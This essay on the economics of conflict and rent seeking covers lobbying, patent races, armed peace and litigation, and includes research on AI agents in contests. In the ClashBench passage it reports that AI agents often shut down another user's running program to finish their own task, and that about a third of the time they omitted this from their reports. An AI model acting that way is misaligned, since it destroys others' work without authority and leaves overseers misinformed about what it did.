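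In conflict, according to Skaperdas and Vaidya, the parties combine costly inputs "adversarially", so that more effort by one side raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other's. By contrast, when one farmer ploughs and another sows, both add to the same harvest. Armies and lobbyists combine their efforts adversarially, but so do employees who compete for a promotion and teams that play a match. The two millers do too, since each extra sack one makes reduces the other's share of the buyers' money.

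Skaperdas and Vaidya therefore add a narrower category, pure conflict, in which the rivals' efforts also have no positive spillovers on third parties. Competition for promotion is not pure conflict if it makes employees work harder on something useful, nor is a sports contest, because the players' efforts make the match better for spectators.

Few activities would qualify as pure conflict if the term were taken literally, because, as Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge, it is hard to find any economic activity that doesn't affect others. Lobbying can help uncover the truth, but it can also spread misinformation, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' lobbying did. Skaperdas and Vaidya are willing to treat lobbying much like violent conflict when its benefits to others are not too large compared with its cost, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

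One of their formulas suggests that these benefits need not grow with spending. It gives an advantage to the side that argues for the truth, which might, for example, win 70 percent of the time when both sides spend the same amount. That percentage is the same whether each side spends 1 or 1,000, so equal increases in spending by both sides don't make the decision any more accurate.

### Adding up the waste

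If the difference is a matter of degree, a calculation is more useful than a line:

waste = total effort − payments received by others − spillovers

Total effort is what the contestants spend. Payments received by others are the part of this spending that goes to someone else without using up resources. Spillovers are benefits to third parties, with harms counted as negative.

The formula leaves out the prize because a change of owner does not affect total income, as Hillman and Long (2017) note of stolen money in *Rent Seeking*. If the contestants value the prize differently, any loss from giving it to a contestant who values it less has to be added.

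Suppose two AI agents sell services for rival firms, and both want a contract worth 100 to the winner. The buyer pays that 100 whichever seller wins, so it is a transfer. With m = 1, each seller spends 25 trying to win the contract.

| What the sellers spend 50 on | Payments received by others | Spillovers | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Non-refundable payments to the buyer | 50 | 0 | 0 |
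| Improving a product, worth 1.2 per unit to users | 0 | 60 | −10 |

Society loses 50 in the first case, loses nothing in the second and gains 10 in the third. Each seller expects to gain 25 in all three cases. If lobbying, paying and improving the product are equally good ways to win, a seller that cares only about its own profit has no reason to choose the one that is best for society. The buyer can influence that choice through its rule for picking a winner.

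A lobbyist's fee is a transfer only to the extent that it exceeds what he could have earned doing useful work. The rest is waste, because he could have spent the time on that work. If the sellers pay lobbyists 50 and those lobbyists could have earned 40 doing useful work, 40 is waste and 10 is a transfer.

Tollison applies similar reasoning to a lobbyist who takes a regulator out to dinner. The waste is the dinner's cost minus its value to the regulator, so a dinner that costs 100 and is worth 60 to him wastes 40. A cash bribe of 100 wastes nothing by this measure, although Tollison stresses that this is not a defence of bribery. A bribe may still lead to a bad decision, and people may compete for the official posts that attract bribes. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies in which lower officials pass bribes up to higher ones, and the money can become the prize in a wasteful contest at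 each level.

Politicians often cannot hand out money openly. Hillman and Long repeat Tullock's example of bus drivers who drive nearly empty buses on routes that make no economic sense. Paying them the same amount to stay at home would be cheaper, but voters would object. Tollison reports an opposing argument by Dougan and Snyder that successful interest groups have strong incentives to replace wasteful spending with transfers. The amount of waste therefore has to be checked in each case.

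The gain of 10 from product improvements also depends on people using both products. If the losing seller's improvements are useless after the contest, only the winner's spending of 25 benefits users. Users then gain 30, and society loses 20. With two equal sellers, society would gain only if each unit spent on the winning product brought users more than 2, instead of more than 1.

Even when society gains overall, the sellers may have spent too much. Suppose the first 25 they spend on improvements is worth 50 to users and the next 25 is worth only 10. Users gain 60 from spending of 50, so society gains 10. It would have gained 25 if the sellers had stopped halfway.

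Waste can also exceed total effort. If the sellers spend their 50 on misleading claims, and each unit spent costs users 0.2, society loses 60.

### Price cuts and stolen customers

Sellers often compete for a contract by cutting their prices. If a seller that could have charged 100 above its costs wins the contract by charging 30 above them, the price cut transfers 70 from the seller to the buyer and doesn't itself use up any resources. The losing seller may have offered a low price too, but it never has to honour the offer.

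A high dissipation rate, D, does not prove waste if it counts money that the contestants pay to other people. Menezes and Quiggin treat a contest as a market in which rivals buy influence, such as votes. For two rivals and a prize of 100, total spending is 33 if each chooses how much influence to buy, 50 if each chooses how much to spend, and 100 if they compete by offering a higher price for influence. In the last case, the contestants spend as much as the prize is worth, but the sellers of influence receive the money. If supplying influence costs the sellers nothing, all of it is a transfer.

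One of Menezes and Quiggin's examples is a company takeover, in which rival buyers can compete by spending more on their campaigns or by offering a higher price for the shares. They suggest that a regulator who wants to protect shareholders might make the rivals compete on price. Shareholders would then receive money that might otherwise have been spent on the campaigns.

Price competition does more than transfer money between buyers and sellers. If the price of a loaf that costs 2 to bake falls from 5 to 3, a person who values it at 4 can buy it, and society gains 2. But preparing a bid takes work, and a losing bid is usually worthless afterwards. A seller may also make up for a low price by doing worse work, which harms a buyer who cannot judge the quality in advance.

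Competition can also attract too many firms. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained why in 1986. A new firm takes some of its customers from existing firms, an effect Mankiw and Whinston called business stealing. The new firm counts the profit from those customers as a gain, although other firms have lost it. When starting a firm is costly, this profit can lead firms to enter even if society would be better off without them.

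In the flour market, suppose that a mill costs 4 to build. Five millers enter, just as five contestants enter a Tullock contest with the same prize and entry cost. The fifth miller raises total output from 75 to 80 sacks and earns 4, which just covers the cost of his mill. Buyers gain about 6.5 from the lower price, but the other four millers lose 9, so society loses about 2.5. Society would be best off with three mills.

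The fifth miller produces flour, but most of what he earns comes at the expense of the other millers. However, Mankiw and Whinston also showed that too few firms, rather than too many, may enter if each offers something different, because buyers may value the extra variety at more than the new firm can charge for it.

*On the Direction of Innovation* describes a related problem in research. Each researcher who joins a line of research reduces the expected reward of everyone else in it, and researchers spread out until every active line offers them the same value. Suppose an easy discovery is worth 60 and needs only one researcher, and the first to finish gets all the credit. On harder problems, each researcher makes progress worth 10 on average without duplicating anyone's work. Six people will work on the easy discovery, since each can expect 60/6 = 10. Five of them add nothing there and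 could together have made progress worth 50 on the harder problems.

### Patents and advertising

Tullock once read a paper that called patents a source of rent seeking because rivals duplicate each other's research. He saw the resemblance between patent races and rent seeking but thought that research could be too slow as well as too fast. In his example, an invention worth $1 million requires solving 12 problems at $100,000 each. After outside researchers have solved two of them, three companies compete to solve the rest. One spends $1 million and gets the patent, while the others spend $800,000 each and get nothing, for a total of $2.6 million.

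But each company may realise it has only one chance in three of winning and wait for others to solve more of the problems. A one-in-three chance of $1 million is worth about $333,000, which would pay for solving only three problems, while a company without rivals could have broken even with ten left. If the companies waited, the public would get the invention later, and the three companies would still duplicate each other's work.

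*Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2014) also concludes that a race can lead to too much or too little research. A laboratory has no reason to care that its investment makes its rivals less likely to win, which pushes it to invest too much. But it also has no reason to count benefits it cannot charge for, such as users' gains from getting the invention earlier, which pushes it to invest too little.

The balance can go either way. Suppose two laboratories compete for a patent worth 100, and their combined investment of 50 produces the discovery after two years on average. Because they are patient, they invest 50 however much the public would gain from an earlier discovery. If each year of waiting costs the public 25, that is the right amount. If it costs 100, they ought to invest 100, which would halve the wait. If it costs only 4, they ought to invest 20, even though the discovery would then take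 five years. The laboratories behave the same way in all three cases, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which case applied.

Adding more competitors can be wasteful even when it does not increase total spending. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that, in their model of search contests, two competitors are best for society, but free entry would bring in more. With no limit on attempts, two firms on average spend as much in total as five, but each keeps trying until it has a better design. If a prototype costs 5, the prize is 100 and design quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the winning design averages about 95.8 with five firms and 96.7 with two.

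Advertising can inform buyers, but it can also cancel out a rival's advertising. Tullock observed that American producers of alcohol and cigarettes seemed delighted with restrictions on television advertising, which let them all spend less without losing market share. He also described how small signs on shared boards replaced the large billboards along interstate highways. Drivers still got the information and had a better view, and the advertisers paid less.

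Advertising can still have value. Tullock pointed out that it helps pay for the media, so readers would probably pay more if a tax reduced it. Suppose two soap makers each spend 25 on advertising. If the advertisements give buyers information worth 5 and pay for programmes worth 30 to viewers, 15 of the 50 spent is wasted. If neither the information nor the programmes had any value, all 50 would be wasted. Tollison adds that firms would agree to stop wasteful advertising if antitrust law allowed them to. But such an agreement could also make it easier for them to keep prices high.

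### AI agents that underbid each other

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents compete for paid work. In the main test of language models, the market lists 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds, and each job has a type and a budget. In each round, an agent can either train one skill or bid for jobs, and it can do up to three jobs. The platform chooses among the bidders by price and reputation, with some randomness. Agents can see each other's reputations but not skills or bids.

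Eight language models from 2025 competed against each other and against two simple fixed strategies. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gained the largest market share, 15 percent, by underbidding. Its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget, and its win rate was 93 percent. GPT-5 had a win rate of only 59 percent, but its winning bids averaged 74 percent of the budget. It gained 14 percent of the market and earned nearly as much as GPT-OSS-120B.

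Chiu and colleagues then had the platform reveal the previous round's winning prices, so that agents could undercut them. Prices fell in every version of the market they tried. Across these versions, winning bids in late rounds averaged 61 percent of the budget when prices were public and 71 percent when they were secret.

On a job with a budget of 100, the winning agent therefore receives 61 instead of 71, and the client keeps the other 10. This is a transfer, so underbidding by itself wastes nothing.

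Agents also tended to train less when prices were public, which may cause another loss. Chiu and colleagues found that this effect was weaker than the effect on prices and varied with how the reputation system worked. Suppose that less training makes the job worth 4 less to the client and saves the agent 1. The client is still 6 better off overall because the price is lower, but society loses 3. If the job is worth 15 less, the client is worse off too.

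Changing how clients pay had a larger benefit. When clients paid agents for the quality of their work instead of a flat fee, the average measure of client benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Agents also trained more on average, although this again varied between versions. Paying for quality makes the contest more like the one where the two sellers improve a product that people use.

An agent can also do well in this market without making it more productive. Chiu and colleagues prompted some GPT-5 agents to assess their own skills, think about their rivals and plan ahead. These agents each won about 14 percent of the market, compared with 9 or 10 percent for GPT-5 agents with standard prompts. Market shares add up to 100 percent, so some of this success came at other agents' expense. Clients would gain only if they got better work or lower prices.

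The results on concentration come from a separate simulation of 100 agents that acted at random and did not use language models. An AI agent can take on many jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations can capture much of the market. The simulation measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same amount and close to 1 when one agent earns nearly everything. It was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could specialise. Concentration is not waste in itself, since it moves income from some agents to others, but it could lead to waste if a dominant agent later raised its prices.

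The simulation leaves out the cost of computing, so an agent that loses a bid misses only the chance to train in that round. Real agents would use computing power to prepare their bids, and the computing power used on losing bids would be wasted unless someone could use the results. Falling prices would then be a poor measure of the total loss, because they would not include what the losers had used.

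### How much has to be known

The formula requires information that is often hard to get. Hillman and Long note that outsiders usually cannot observe the resources people use to seek rents, and that the winners tend to credit their own effort and competence for their success. Tullock thought that a full comparison of the costs and gains of competition would require "divine knowledge", because nobody knows what an ideally coordinated industry would look like.

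Tollison suggests a less demanding comparison, in which a lock or a lawyer is wasteful only to the extent that people could feasibly move the resources to a better use. A country with many thieves would be richer if nobody needed locks, but one owner who stopped buying them would just lose his property. The amount of waste therefore depends on whether the alternative is a world without thieves or a reform that somebody could carry out. Any such comparison also takes existing ownership for granted, which is a problem when the parties disagree about who owns what.

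Rough estimates may still be enough for many cases. If none of the spending is a transfer, society gains only when each unit of effort brings third parties more than one unit of benefit. Lobbying for a fixed number of import licences almost certainly falls short, because buyers get the same goods whoever holds the licences. A baker who gets up at three to make better bread may well exceed this threshold if her customers like the bread much more. For a patent race or an advertising campaign, the benefit could be more or less than one unit, and the only way to find out is to look at the effects on people outside the contest.

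## Which cases does the definition get wrong?

The appropriation share measures conflict by the effort people spend on taking and guarding. Two rival definitions are based on results instead. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay about very capable AI systems, defines costly conflict as an outcome that everyone involved would prefer to replace with some other outcome. A more familiar definition is that conflict occurs when one party harms another to get what it wants.

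The three definitions agree about most wars but disagree about many other cases.

| Case | Effort spent on taking and guarding | Would everyone involved prefer another outcome? | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed peace | High | Yes, the same division without the arms | Threatened, not done |
| Theft that nobody resists | Almost none | Hardly, since the thief wants to keep the goods | High |
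| Open war | High, but burnt fields don't count | Yes, unless a side wants the other to suffer | High |
| Price competition | Only the work of winning customers | Sellers would, buyers wouldn't | Rivals lose sales |
| Guarding one's goods | All of it counts | Yes, no guards and a small payment to the would-be thief | None |
| A lawsuit that uncovers the truth | High | The two sides might, but not the people who needed the truth | Depends on who was in the right |

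### Taking a lot with little effort

Suppose a thief spends one hour carrying off 50 sacks of grain from a farmer who doesn't resist. If they have 200 hours between them, the appropriation share is 0.5 percent, and it would be the same if he had taken only five sacks. Under Clifton's definition, there is also very little conflict, because the thief would refuse any outcome that gave him less grain. At most, both could agree that the farmer delivers the grain himself, which would save the thief the hour of carrying. Only the harm definition reflects the farmer's loss of 50 sacks.

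The appropriation share rises if the farmer responds by buying locks. But he may instead plant less and rest more, because he expects to lose much of what he grows. If he works 40 hours less, the two of them lose 40 sacks of grain, but the share stays at 0.5 percent because rest is neither production nor appropriation.

AI agents can also take things with very little effort. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 AI models computer tasks that needed something another program was already using, such as memory, disk space or a locked file. In one case, a user asked GPT-5.5 to start training a model on a graphics processor that was already running another. The agent shut down the running model, started the training and reported only that the training was under way. In 44.5 percent of all runs without special instructions, agents completed their own task and made the other one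 fail. In about a third of these takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

An agent can shut down another program with a single command. A measure based on the agent's effort would therefore score the takeover close to zero, even if the program's owner lost days of work.

### Arms without fighting

Armed peace is the opposite case, since the two sides can put a great deal of effort into arming without anyone attacking. It counts as a problem under both Clifton's definition and the appropriation share, because each side would prefer the same division without arming. But the appropriation share can be higher in peace than in war.

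Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, shows that this depends on how rivals who settle divide the prize. Suppose two sides compete for a prize of 100, m is 1, and a war would destroy 40 of the prize. If they expect to fight, each spends 15 on arms. If they expect to settle and divide the prize in proportion to their arms, each spends 25, because arms now win a share of 100 instead of 60. If each side has resources of 100, the appropriation share is 15 percent in war and 25 percent in peace. Yet each side gains 25 in peace and only 15 in war, because settling destroys none of the prize, so judging by the appropriation share alone would wrongly favor war.

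Other rules for dividing the prize lead to less arming. If the two sides split equally whatever they save by not fighting, each spends 15 on arms, the same as in war, and gains 35. If custom gives each side half regardless of its arms, neither side spends anything on them and each gains 50. Skaperdas concludes that norms can greatly change how much rivals arm, even where military power is the only means of enforcement.

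Garfinkel and Skaperdas find no case for rivals to arm more in peace than in war when they produce what they fight over. Suppose two farmers have 100 hours each, m is 1, and a war would destroy 40 percent of the harvest. Each spends 50 hours on arms whether they expect to fight or to divide the harvest in proportion to their arms. Destruction reduces the value of the grain a farmer can win and the value of the grain he gives up by arming by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. If they instead split the grain saved by peace equally, each spends only 37.5 hours on arms.

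This changes if heavier arms cause more destruction. Chang and Luo prove in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* that two equal rivals who split the savings from peace will then always arm more for a settlement than for a war. In a war, a farmer's extra weapons destroy more of the grain he hopes to win, so he has a reason to arm less. In a settlement nobody uses the weapons, so that reason disappears.

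For example, suppose the damage from each farmer's weapons rises with the cube of the hours he spends on them, and 40 hours of arming destroys five sacks. If the farmers fight, each spends 40 hours on arms. Together they grow 120 sacks and destroy 10, so each gets 55 on average. If they settle, each spends 46 hours on arms and gets 54 sacks. Peace then has a higher appropriation share than war and leaves both farmers slightly worse off.

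The comparison depends on Chang and Luo's assumption that the farmers decide whether to fight at the same time as they decide how much to arm. Once each farmer has spent 46 hours on arms, fighting would give him about 46 sacks on average, compared with 54 from settling. Farmers who could wait until then to decide would therefore settle.

If the weapons in this example become four times as destructive, settling becomes the better choice, with about 60 sacks each compared with 59 from fighting. The farmers also arm less, and the appropriation share in peace falls from 46 to 40 percent. But a war fought with those arms would now destroy 40 sacks instead of 15. The share can therefore fall even as the damage to be expected if peace fails grows. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, which Chang and Luo describe, people fought less often when destruction depended on the amount of arms.

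In another of Skaperdas's models, rivals in an armed peace must pay for arms every year, while a war settles their dispute permanently. Suppose a field yields 100 a year, a war would reduce the yield to 80 from then on, and each side values next year's income half as much as this year's. Each side spends 40 on arms in either case. In peace, it receives 50 a year and keeps 10 after paying for arms, which is worth 20 in total. In war, it pays for arms only once and has an even chance of winning 80 a year. That chance is worth 80, or 40 after paying for arms, so both sides choose war.

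A lasting agreement to disarm would be worth 100 to each of them, so the war is still costly conflict by Clifton's definition. The model assumes that nobody can enforce such an agreement and that the loser never recovers. Under those assumptions, caring more about the future makes war more likely, because the future cost of staying armed matters more.

Skaperdas suggests that people sometimes go to court for a similar reason. A ruling can settle who owns something for years and discourage others from suing only to extract a settlement. A trial may therefore cost someone more than a settlement this year but reduce what they spend on legal disputes over a lifetime.

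### Whose preferences count

Under Clifton's definition, whether something is costly conflict depends on who counts as a party. Two bakers who have cut the price of a loaf from 5 to 3 would both like to return to 5. Their price war is costly conflict if only the bakers count, but not if their customers count too, because the customers would lose from the higher price.

The same problem arises with lawsuits. Suppose a driver and a carmaker each spend 20 on a lawsuit about faulty brakes. Both would have preferred to settle for the same amount and avoid these costs. But if the trial shows that the brakes are dangerous, other drivers may gain far more than the 40 spent in total. The appropriation share includes all 40 whether or not the trial reveals anything, whereas a calculation of waste would subtract the other drivers' gain.

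The definition also gives the wrong answer when people want to hurt each other. If two farmers each care only about having more grain than the other, no change can please both, so the definition doesn't count even a war that burns both harvests as costly conflict. Clifton acknowledges this exception and adds another, agents who would rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement they don't want. He thinks these extremes are unlikely, but that milder spite makes conflict more likely by leaving fewer settlements that people prefer to fighting. The appropriation share does include the farmers' war, because it counts hours regardless of motive.

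In other cases Clifton's definition is too broad. Two hunters could catch a stag together, but each settles for a hare because he doubts the other will help. Both would prefer the stag, so the outcome meets the definition, even though neither has taken or tried to take anything from the other.

### Who is entitled to what

"Taking" suggests that the thing belonged to someone else. Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, gives the example of someone taking a watch from another person's hand. Whether this is aggression depends on whose watch it is.

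The appropriation share avoids part of this problem because it refers to what people hold, whether or not they have a right to it. If a thief spends two hours stealing a watch and its owner spends three hours getting it back, they have spent five hours on appropriation. An observer can add up these hours without knowing who owns the watch, but he can't tell from the total who was in the wrong. The harm definition needs a rule about ownership from the start, because without one the thief's loss of the watch would count the same as the owner's.

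Possession doesn't settle every case, though. Suppose two families claim the same orchard, and a member of one spends an hour picking apples there. The same work is production if the orchard belongs to the picker's family and appropriation if it belongs to the other. Building a fence is likewise part of farming if it keeps out wild boar but appropriation if it keeps out the neighbours, and many fences do both.

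Fences also show why a lower appropriation share isn't always a good target. If the government banned them while the raiders were still there, the farmer who spent 20 of his 100 hours on a fence could lose much more than the 20 sacks he gave up to build it.

The AI agents in *ClashBench* faced an ownership problem too. They were technically able to stop the other program, but as Xie and colleagues point out, they couldn't infer from this who owned it or whether anyone had authorised them to stop it. The benchmark treats the program that was there first as protected. If the two tasks can't run together, the agent is supposed to explain this to the user and let them decide.

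This is a cautious rule for an agent that doesn't know who owns what. But if the other program were an old job that the same user had forgotten to stop, ending it would take nothing from anybody. In the experiments, an instruction that allowed agents to stop local programs increased takeovers. Whether those takeovers are seizures depends on whether the person who gave permission had the right to give it. An instruction to leave existing tasks alone reduced takeovers but did not eliminate them, and the agents can't claim permission for the ones that remained.

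In politics, people often disagree about which rights everyone starts with. Suppose importers lobby to abolish a tariff and domestic manufacturers lobby to keep it. If everyone has a right to trade freely, the manufacturers are taking money from importers and consumers, but if the manufacturers have a right to the protection they already enjoy, the importers are taking from them. Makovi, drawing on an earlier paper by Ricketts, argues that economists should at least state whether their baseline is an ideal set of property rights or the existing one.

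A redistributive tax, such as one that pays for pensions, takes what belongs to taxpayers if they are entitled to everything they earned, but gives pensioners their due if they are entitled to support. The appropriation share counts both groups' lobbying either way, so it can't show whether the tax is just.

### Is lobbying a waste if lobbyists get paid?

Makovi also questions whether economists can call appropriation wasteful. Tullock counted the effort spent on stealing and preventing theft as a loss, but Makovi replies that lobbyists, lock makers and the builders of a tunnel to nowhere earn income from it, and they are members of society too. He argues that if some people gain and others lose, an economist who says society has lost is making an ethical judgement about whose gains matter more.

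Makovi also rejects the claim that lobbyists could do something more productive, because what counts as productive depends on who is judging. If that claim were valid, he says, an economist could also call it wasteful for observant Jews to rest on the Sabbath. He still objects to rent seeking, but on moral grounds, because it makes people pay higher taxes or prices against their will. He thinks that would be wrong even if total wealth stayed the same.

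This objection is weaker than it looks, because a lobbyist gains only the difference between his pay and what he could earn in other work. Suppose, as before, that two firms spend 50 on lobbyists who could earn 40 elsewhere. The firms could toss a coin for the import licence and pay the lobbyists 15 to take the other jobs. The lobbyists would then have 55 instead of 50, the firms would save 35, and the new employers would get work they think is worth at least 40. Everyone involved would prefer this, so we can call the lobbying wasteful without weighing the firms' interests against the lobbyists'.

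The reply has limits. If firms actually paid lobbyists to stay away, more people might become lobbyists to collect the payment. And if a reform abolishes the licences without compensating anyone, the lobbyists lose, so Makovi is right that recommending it requires a judgement about whose interests matter more. But that judgement is about who should bear the loss from ending the contest, and the contest can be wasteful whoever bears it.

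Makovi accepts one economic argument against rent seeking. When a city limits the number of taxis, the first drivers to receive permits gain from higher fares. Later drivers have to buy the permits, and the price uses up the extra income they can expect. Passengers still pay more, but the later drivers are no better off. Yet abolishing the permits would hurt a driver who had just bought one.

### Becker and Tullock on redistribution

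Tullock's view of redistribution also conflicts with that of Gary Becker, an economist who modelled politics as competition between pressure groups. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) compares the two. Becker focused on deadweight losses, the value lost when taxes and subsidies change what people do, for example by leading them to work less. Because of these losses, taxpayers lose more than a dollar for every dollar redistributed, and recipients gain less than a dollar. Taxpayers therefore have a stronger reason to lobby than recipients do, and they fight hardest against the most wasteful policies. Becker concluded that only policies with low deadweight losses would survive.

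Tullock counted the cost of the political struggle too. Suppose a transfer would be worth 80 to its recipients and cost taxpayers 120, so the deadweight loss is 40. In a Tullock contest with m = 1, the taxpayers spend about 29 and the recipients 19. The taxpayers win more often, as Becker's argument suggests, but the transfer still goes through 40 percent of the time, so the average deadweight loss is 16. The two groups also spend 48 on lobbying. If that spending uses up resources, Becker left out a cost three times as large as the average deadweight loss.

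Hillman and Ursprung quote a 1985 paper in which Becker wrote that a measure of efficiency should also subtract spending on political pressure, but he left this spending out when he drew his conclusions. They also report a 2003 reply by Toke Aidt, who added rent seeking to Becker's model and found that Becker's argument works only if every group is organised and active. Taxpayers may prefer to stay passive, especially when the deadweight loss is high, so the worst policies can win.

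Donald Wittman defended political efficiency differently, arguing that voters are well informed and that spending by interest groups doesn't distract them from choosing efficient policies. Hillman and Ursprung side with Tullock, who thought politicians disguise transfers, as with the nearly empty buses. If Wittman were right about voters, politicians would gain nothing from this disguise.

Another problem for Tullock's account is that lobbying seems to cost much less than his theory predicts. One explanation is that members of a large group leave the lobbying to each other. Suppose two towns, each with 1,000 residents, want the same hospital, which is worth 100 to every resident of the town that gets it. A formula that Hillman and Ursprung give for m = 1 implies that the residents of both towns together spend only 50, although the hospital is worth 100,000 to the winning town. If each town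 could make its residents act as one, the two towns would spend 50,000.

Large political transfers can therefore resemble the theft that nobody resists, with a lot at stake and little effort spent on the contest. The appropriation share would then be low, but the policy could still be very costly. The share omits the work that people stop doing because of taxes, which Becker's deadweight losses capture, and the fuel and labour used to run empty buses, which Tullock's argument about disguised transfers covers.

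### Choosing a definition

The appropriation share is most useful for asking how much time and money people could put to other uses if they no longer had to take or guard things. Researchers can use it to compare a cold war, a crime wave and a lobbying campaign without deciding who is in the right. They need separate figures for destruction, the value that changes hands and the production people give up because they expect to lose it.

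Clifton's definition is better for finding out why people fail to reach an agreement that would help them all. He lists three main causes. Each side may be unsure how strong or determined the other is. They may be unable to make binding promises, as when two countries would like to draw lots for a holy site but know that the loser would have no reason to give it up. Or each may have already committed itself to a demand the other can't accept. Inspections can help with the first problem and outside guarantees with the second, but a greater ability to make binding commitments could make the third worse. So two disputes with the same appropriation share may need opposite treatment.

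The harm definition suits questions about protection and compensation, once there is a rule about who owns what. When an AI agent shuts down someone else's program, the owner needs to know what the shutdown destroyed and who should pay for it, and can't learn either from the amount of computing power the agent used.

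## What happens when AI makes contests cheaper to fight?

An AI system can draft a legal complaint, a grant proposal or a letter to an insurer in minutes. In a Tullock contest, making effort less expensive for every contestant equally leaves spending on appropriation unchanged, because contestants use the savings to write more. This result leaves out the work of reading everything they write, which matters a great deal here.

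### Lawsuits

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply similar reasoning to American law. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a good settlement. The outcome often depends on whether one side's work is better than the other's. If AI makes both sides more productive, each may have to do more work to get the same result. Legal work without an opponent, such as estate planning, doesn't have this problem.

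Suppose a lawsuit is worth 100 and m = 1, so each side spends 25. If a page of argument costs 1, each side files 25 pages. If AI cuts the cost to 0.10, each files 250 pages, still spends 25 and still wins half the time. If reading a page costs the court 0.05, the court's cost rises from 2.50 to 25, and the total cost of the dispute rises from 52.50 to 75. A page limit would prevent some of this, and Curl and colleagues note that courts often impose one.

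Curl and colleagues' main evidence is historical. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, digital search could have saved a lot of money. But a lawyer can ask for far more than he needs, or bury the other side in irrelevant files. Among the 200 largest American companies, average litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused. The cost and page figures also come from groups with an interest in limiting discovery.

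In discovery, unlike in a Tullock contest, a request can cost little to send and a lot to answer. The side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms, so a litigant can win by raising its opponent's costs. AI that makes requests cheaper would then increase spending, while AI that makes answers cheaper could reduce it. Engstrom and Gelbach, who study how legal software shifts costs and information between opponents, hope that document-sorting software will eventually make discovery more efficient, but they aren't certain it will. Judges may also allow broader requests once each document costs less to find.

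Some lawsuits were already wasteful. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $1 million to litigate, with each side paying half. The dissipation rate, D, was therefore above 100 percent, unless the parties were also fighting over something beyond the case, such as a reputation for never giving in.

### Disputes between consumers and companies

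In a consumer dispute, the company used to have lawyers and the consumer usually didn't. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the contracts scholar Hoffman describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent by $6 after she complained about broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT write a letter that cited the housing code and called the increase retaliation, and she got the machines fixed.

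A letter like that used to signal that the sender had money for a lawyer and would probably persist. Once anyone can produce one for free, companies will look instead for steps that still take money or effort, such as a complaint to a regulator or an appearance in court. Companies also use AI to reply. At the insurer Allstate, AI writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages that claims staff send each day. Hoffman expects companies to make their grounds for refusing claims vaguer and their deadlines stricter, because AI is good at attacking clear exclusions. He concludes that society will waste resources on an arms race that only moves money around.

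Hoffman adds in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* that this balance may not last. He thinks AI companies are selling computing power below its long-run price to win customers. When the price rises, consumers will limit their use, while companies will keep refusing claims at almost no cost per claim.

In the ratio form, a price rise that affects both sides equally wouldn't change anyone's chances, so Hoffman's prediction needs some difference between the sides. One difference that seems plausible is that a company can spread the cost of a single system over thousands of disputes. The price rise itself is less certain. *Agentic Inequality* (2025), a paper on who will benefit from AI agents, considers the opposite case, in which running AI models keeps getting cheaper.

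### More people suing without a lawyer

People without lawyers now file a larger share of US federal lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people without lawyers was about 11 percent for years, but reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came in cases that mainly require a clear written account, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and was absent from patent and securities cases.

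eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the numbers of lawsuits. People without lawyers filed about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022, 41,490 in 2025 and 29,323 in 2026 by May.

These cases also take up more of the courts' time. By mid-2025, they were adding 158 percent more entries to each court's records in their first 180 days than the average before AI. This increase reflects both more cases and more activity within each case.

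Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the change. Everyone got access at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that the share of people without lawyers had already risen from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012. It suggests rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement as other causes. But debt is a better explanation for people being sued than for people filing suits. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, counts only plaintiffs and finds almost the same rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, even after adjusting for earlier trends.

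Measuring AI use directly is harder. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers calibrated their method on filings that cited invented cases. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that the share also exceeds a third in San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

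It is less clear whether AI helps people who represent themselves win. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of their cases, but Georgetown Law reads the same data as showing that they lose 6 percent less and settle 3 percent more. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions other data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often.

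### Applications and submissions

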